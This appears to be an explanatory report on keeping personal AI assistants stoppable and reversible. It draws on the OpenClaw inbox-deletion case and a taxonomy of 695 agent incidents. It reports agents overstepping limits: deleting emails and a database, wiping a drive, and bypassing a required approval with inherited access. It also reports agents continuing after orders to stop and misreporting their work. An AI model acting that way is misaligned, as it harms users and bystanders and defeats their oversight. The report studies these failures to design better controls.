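The off-switch game assumes that the switch works, but an assistant can keep going after its user tells it to stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her main inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). OpenClaw had performed well on a small test inbox for weeks, but this time it began deleting emails without asking. Yue repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, and it kept going. She had to run to her computer to end the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

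Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake" because the full inbox was too large for the safeguards that had worked in the test. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects". Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room for more text. If the summary leaves out an instruction to wait, the model no longer has that instruction.

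Yue's original instruction and her orders to stop were all messages to the model. A model weighs such messages against its other input, and can misread or lose them. A limit enforced outside the model, like the one that stops Gemini from paying deposits over the phone, applies however the model handles its messages. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission to read her inbox but not to change it, the email service would have refused every deletion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* draws a similar lesson from the case, and it applies to standing rules too, which are firm only if other software enforces them. OpenClaw's apology afterwards included the promise "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise does little to prevent a repeat unless someone also changes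 what the agent is able to do.

Enforced limits can fail too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's programming agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass the required approval by a second person, and it took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Withdrawing access doesn't always work either. Vogel mentions a tester who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account from Instinct.

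Some actions are too fast for a user to stop. Wang and colleagues describe a programming agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. For slower tasks, a personal assistant needs a stop control that works from the user's phone, ends the program, cancels whatever is waiting to run and cuts off access to the user's accounts. The assistant should also have a speed limit. If OpenClaw had been able to delete only five emails a minute, Yue would have had about 40 minutes to stop it before it had deleted 200.

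### What can be undone, and by whom

Stopping an assistant doesn't reverse what it has already done. Some actions are easy to reverse, but the user can reverse others only with help from someone who had no part in the task.

| Action | Who can undo it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft or adding a private calendar entry | The user | A few seconds |
| Moving an email to the trash | The user, until the service empties it | A few minutes, if the user notices in time |
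| Booking a table | The user or the restaurant | Perhaps a fee, or an empty table |
| Buying a product | The seller | Postage, time, sometimes the full price |
| Giving up a place in a queue | Whoever runs the queue | Someone else may lose the place |
| Permanently deleting a file | Anyone with a backup | Everything, if there is no backup |
| Sending a message or disclosing a fact | Nobody, once someone has read it | An apology or a correction at best |

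A deletion can belong in either of two rows, depending on the command. Wang and colleagues describe Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted. They also describe a user who asked Google's programming agent Antigravity to clear one project's temporary files. Antigravity instead wiped an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

An assistant's mistake may harm people other than its user. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed a member from a waiting list. When asked to put the member back, it reported that it couldn't. The member had no connection with the agent or its user and no way to object.

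Wang and colleagues argue that developers can't add reversibility to an interface afterwards, because it depends on what the agent has permission to do. This is right for permanent deletion, and it supports giving an assistant a command that moves files to the trash but none that destroys them. The argument is too strong for messages, since an email program can let users "undo" a message by waiting before sending it.

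### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

These cases come from a taxonomy of failures that Wang and colleagues published in November. They began with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and searched for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They removed duplicates, read the source reports, and excluded cases with no real agent, no actual failure, or a failure that didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. This left 695 incidents. Two researchers sorted these by what had gone wrong, revising the categories more than 16 times. They then independently coded a fifth of the incidents and mostly agreed.

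In 453 incidents the agent had low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in each action. In the other 242 it had high autonomy and worked alone between the points where the user was involved. An incident can count under several of the 12 failure modes.

| Failure mode | Low | High | Typical form at low autonomy | Typical form at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | 63 | 25 | A chatbot passes as a person or professional | People mistake whose authority the agent's actions carry |
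| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | A text names a false source | Nobody can trace work that passed through many steps |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | The user misses one action or setting | The user can't see work in the background or still to come |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | The user can't redirect an exchange | Limits set beforehand don't hold |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | One output goes beyond the request | The agent takes unrequested actions in other apps or affecting other people |
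| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | A wrong output looks right | An error spreads into later steps |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | An output takes effect as soon as it appears | A series of actions ends before anyone can react |
| Failed intervention | 25 | 17 | The agent continues after an objection | The agent continues after an order to stop |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | A false statement can't be corrected or comes back | Nobody can reverse the action |
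| Drift over time | 43 | 13 | The agent adapts in unwanted ways | Many small decisions lead away from the goal |
| Overextended authority | 16 | 28 | Access to data outlasts permission | The agent uses old permissions for new decisions |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | The user relies on it emotionally | The user stops supervising it |

All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, so giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of a failure but doesn't rule it out. Highly autonomous agents account for most of the cases in only two types, those where nobody had time to intervene and those where the agent's authority had spread. Wang and colleagues don't treat such differences as evidence of how common each failure is.

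Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on both the model and how a company has set up the product. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A version that could only report back would have returned a list. The example is persuasive, but the incidents they discuss don't include the same model doing the same task under different settings. Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators run that comparison.

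The collection is also incomplete, and it probably over-represents severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the highly autonomous agents are recent, so the comparison partly reflects newer technology. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all, a quarter of the relevant ones, though all 23 fitted the existing categories.

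Failures that nobody noticed are missing from the public record. It can include a deleted database, but it is unlikely to include a friend's message that never reached the user or a bike that sold for $27 too little. Even failures that become public can take a long time to emerge. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's collection of 59 agent incidents, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light.

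### Drafts and delays

A draft is the safest option for a message, because nothing happens until the user sends it. But checking a draft takes more of the user's time than the alternatives, and people overlook things in drafts, as the privacy experiments showed. Drafts are also little use on a phone call, because the host expects an answer at once.

Delayed execution gives the user time to cancel an action before it happens. For example, the assistant might notify the user of an email and hold it for ten minutes before sending it. The delay has to suit how often the user looks at their phone. If someone checks it at random moments, once an hour on average, they have a 15% chance of seeing the notification within ten minutes and an 86% chance within two hours. Two hours is fine for a thank-you note but too long for booking a table that the restaurant won't hold. Even a long delay doesn't replace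 approval when a message could do serious harm.

An undo period after the action is more convenient when the action allows one. Email services can keep deleted messages for some weeks, and an assistant can choose restaurants with free cancellation. But free cancellation moves the cost to the restaurant, and if assistants book more readily because of it, restaurants will probably require deposits more often.

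### Reviewing choices after the fact

These remedies don't help with a problem the user never learns about. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and want interfaces that help users regain their understanding of the situation during and after a task. For a personal assistant, this could be a short summary of the choices it made. After the dinner booking, it might read, "I compared four restaurants, turned down a quieter table at 8:30, and didn't pass on three messages." The user could then question each of these choices, which they couldn't do if the assistant only said "Your table is booked."

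Agents often misreport their work, so ordinary software should produce as much of this summary as possible from records of calls, searches and messages. The model would still have to judge which choices were worth mentioning, and it couldn't list a restaurant it never found.

Users could also check a few past decisions at random. If an assistant handles 5% of messages badly, a random sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 30 has a 79% chance. If a mistake occurs once in a thousand messages, even a sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of including one. Sampling can reveal frequent mistakes but will rarely catch a single disastrous one, and it comes too late to prevent the mistakes it finds.

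A user who checks a sample of the assistant's work should draw it from everything the assistant received, not just from what it did. Ten random emails from the inbox can reveal a message that the assistant wrongly ignored, which wouldn't appear in its list of sent replies. For purchases, the user would have to look at what else was on sale that day. Few people will do this often, but five minutes a month might be enough to discover that the assistant never passes on messages from one friend. Small price differences are much harder to find this way because they show up only across many comparable purchases. Consumer organisations could test for them by giving several assistants the same shopping list.
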